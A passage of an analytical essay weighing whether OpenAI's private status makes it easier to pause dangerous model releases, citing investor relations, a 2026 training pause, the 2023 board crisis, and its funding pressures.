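Altman's case for staying private is that OpenAI may soon face strange decisions that public shareholders would make harder. A listing would indeed make it harder to communicate with investors. While unlisted, OpenAI could privately explain to its main investors why a model was too dangerous to release. A listed company generally can't give important information to selected shareholders unless they agree to keep it confidential, and halting a release without explanation could make its share price fall sharply.

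OpenAI has also shown that it can slow down while private. In August 2026 it paused some training and testing of its Astra models until it could run the work under stricter security. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. Nobody can say whether a listed OpenAI would have done the same, but a pause would have affected its share price.

Private ownership didn't protect the nonprofit's board in November 2023, though. When it dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them all. Altman returned within five days. His dismissal had put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Employees had other reasons to object, including the board's failure to explain itself, but their wealth was at stake even though OpenAI wasn't listed.

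Private investors can also withhold money, which is a stronger threat to a company that spends more than it earns. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reported that some investors cut their commitments in October 2026 during a fall in AI shares. The stock market had affected OpenAI within weeks, even though the company wasn't listed. By December, Brockman had made revenue the company's guiding measure.

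Some of the largest private holders, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, also supply OpenAI and lose orders as soon as it slows down, so they have a second reason to want faster growth. A pension fund with shares in hundreds of companies, by contrast, might lose more from a major AI accident than it gained from one early release.

An IPO could make a pause easier to afford. At a cash burn of $45 billion a year, raising $60 billion would fund OpenAI for another 16 months. But if it spent the money on more data centres, as its plans suggest, it would soon have to sell more shares. If a pause then lowered the share price, OpenAI would have to sell more shares to raise the same amount.
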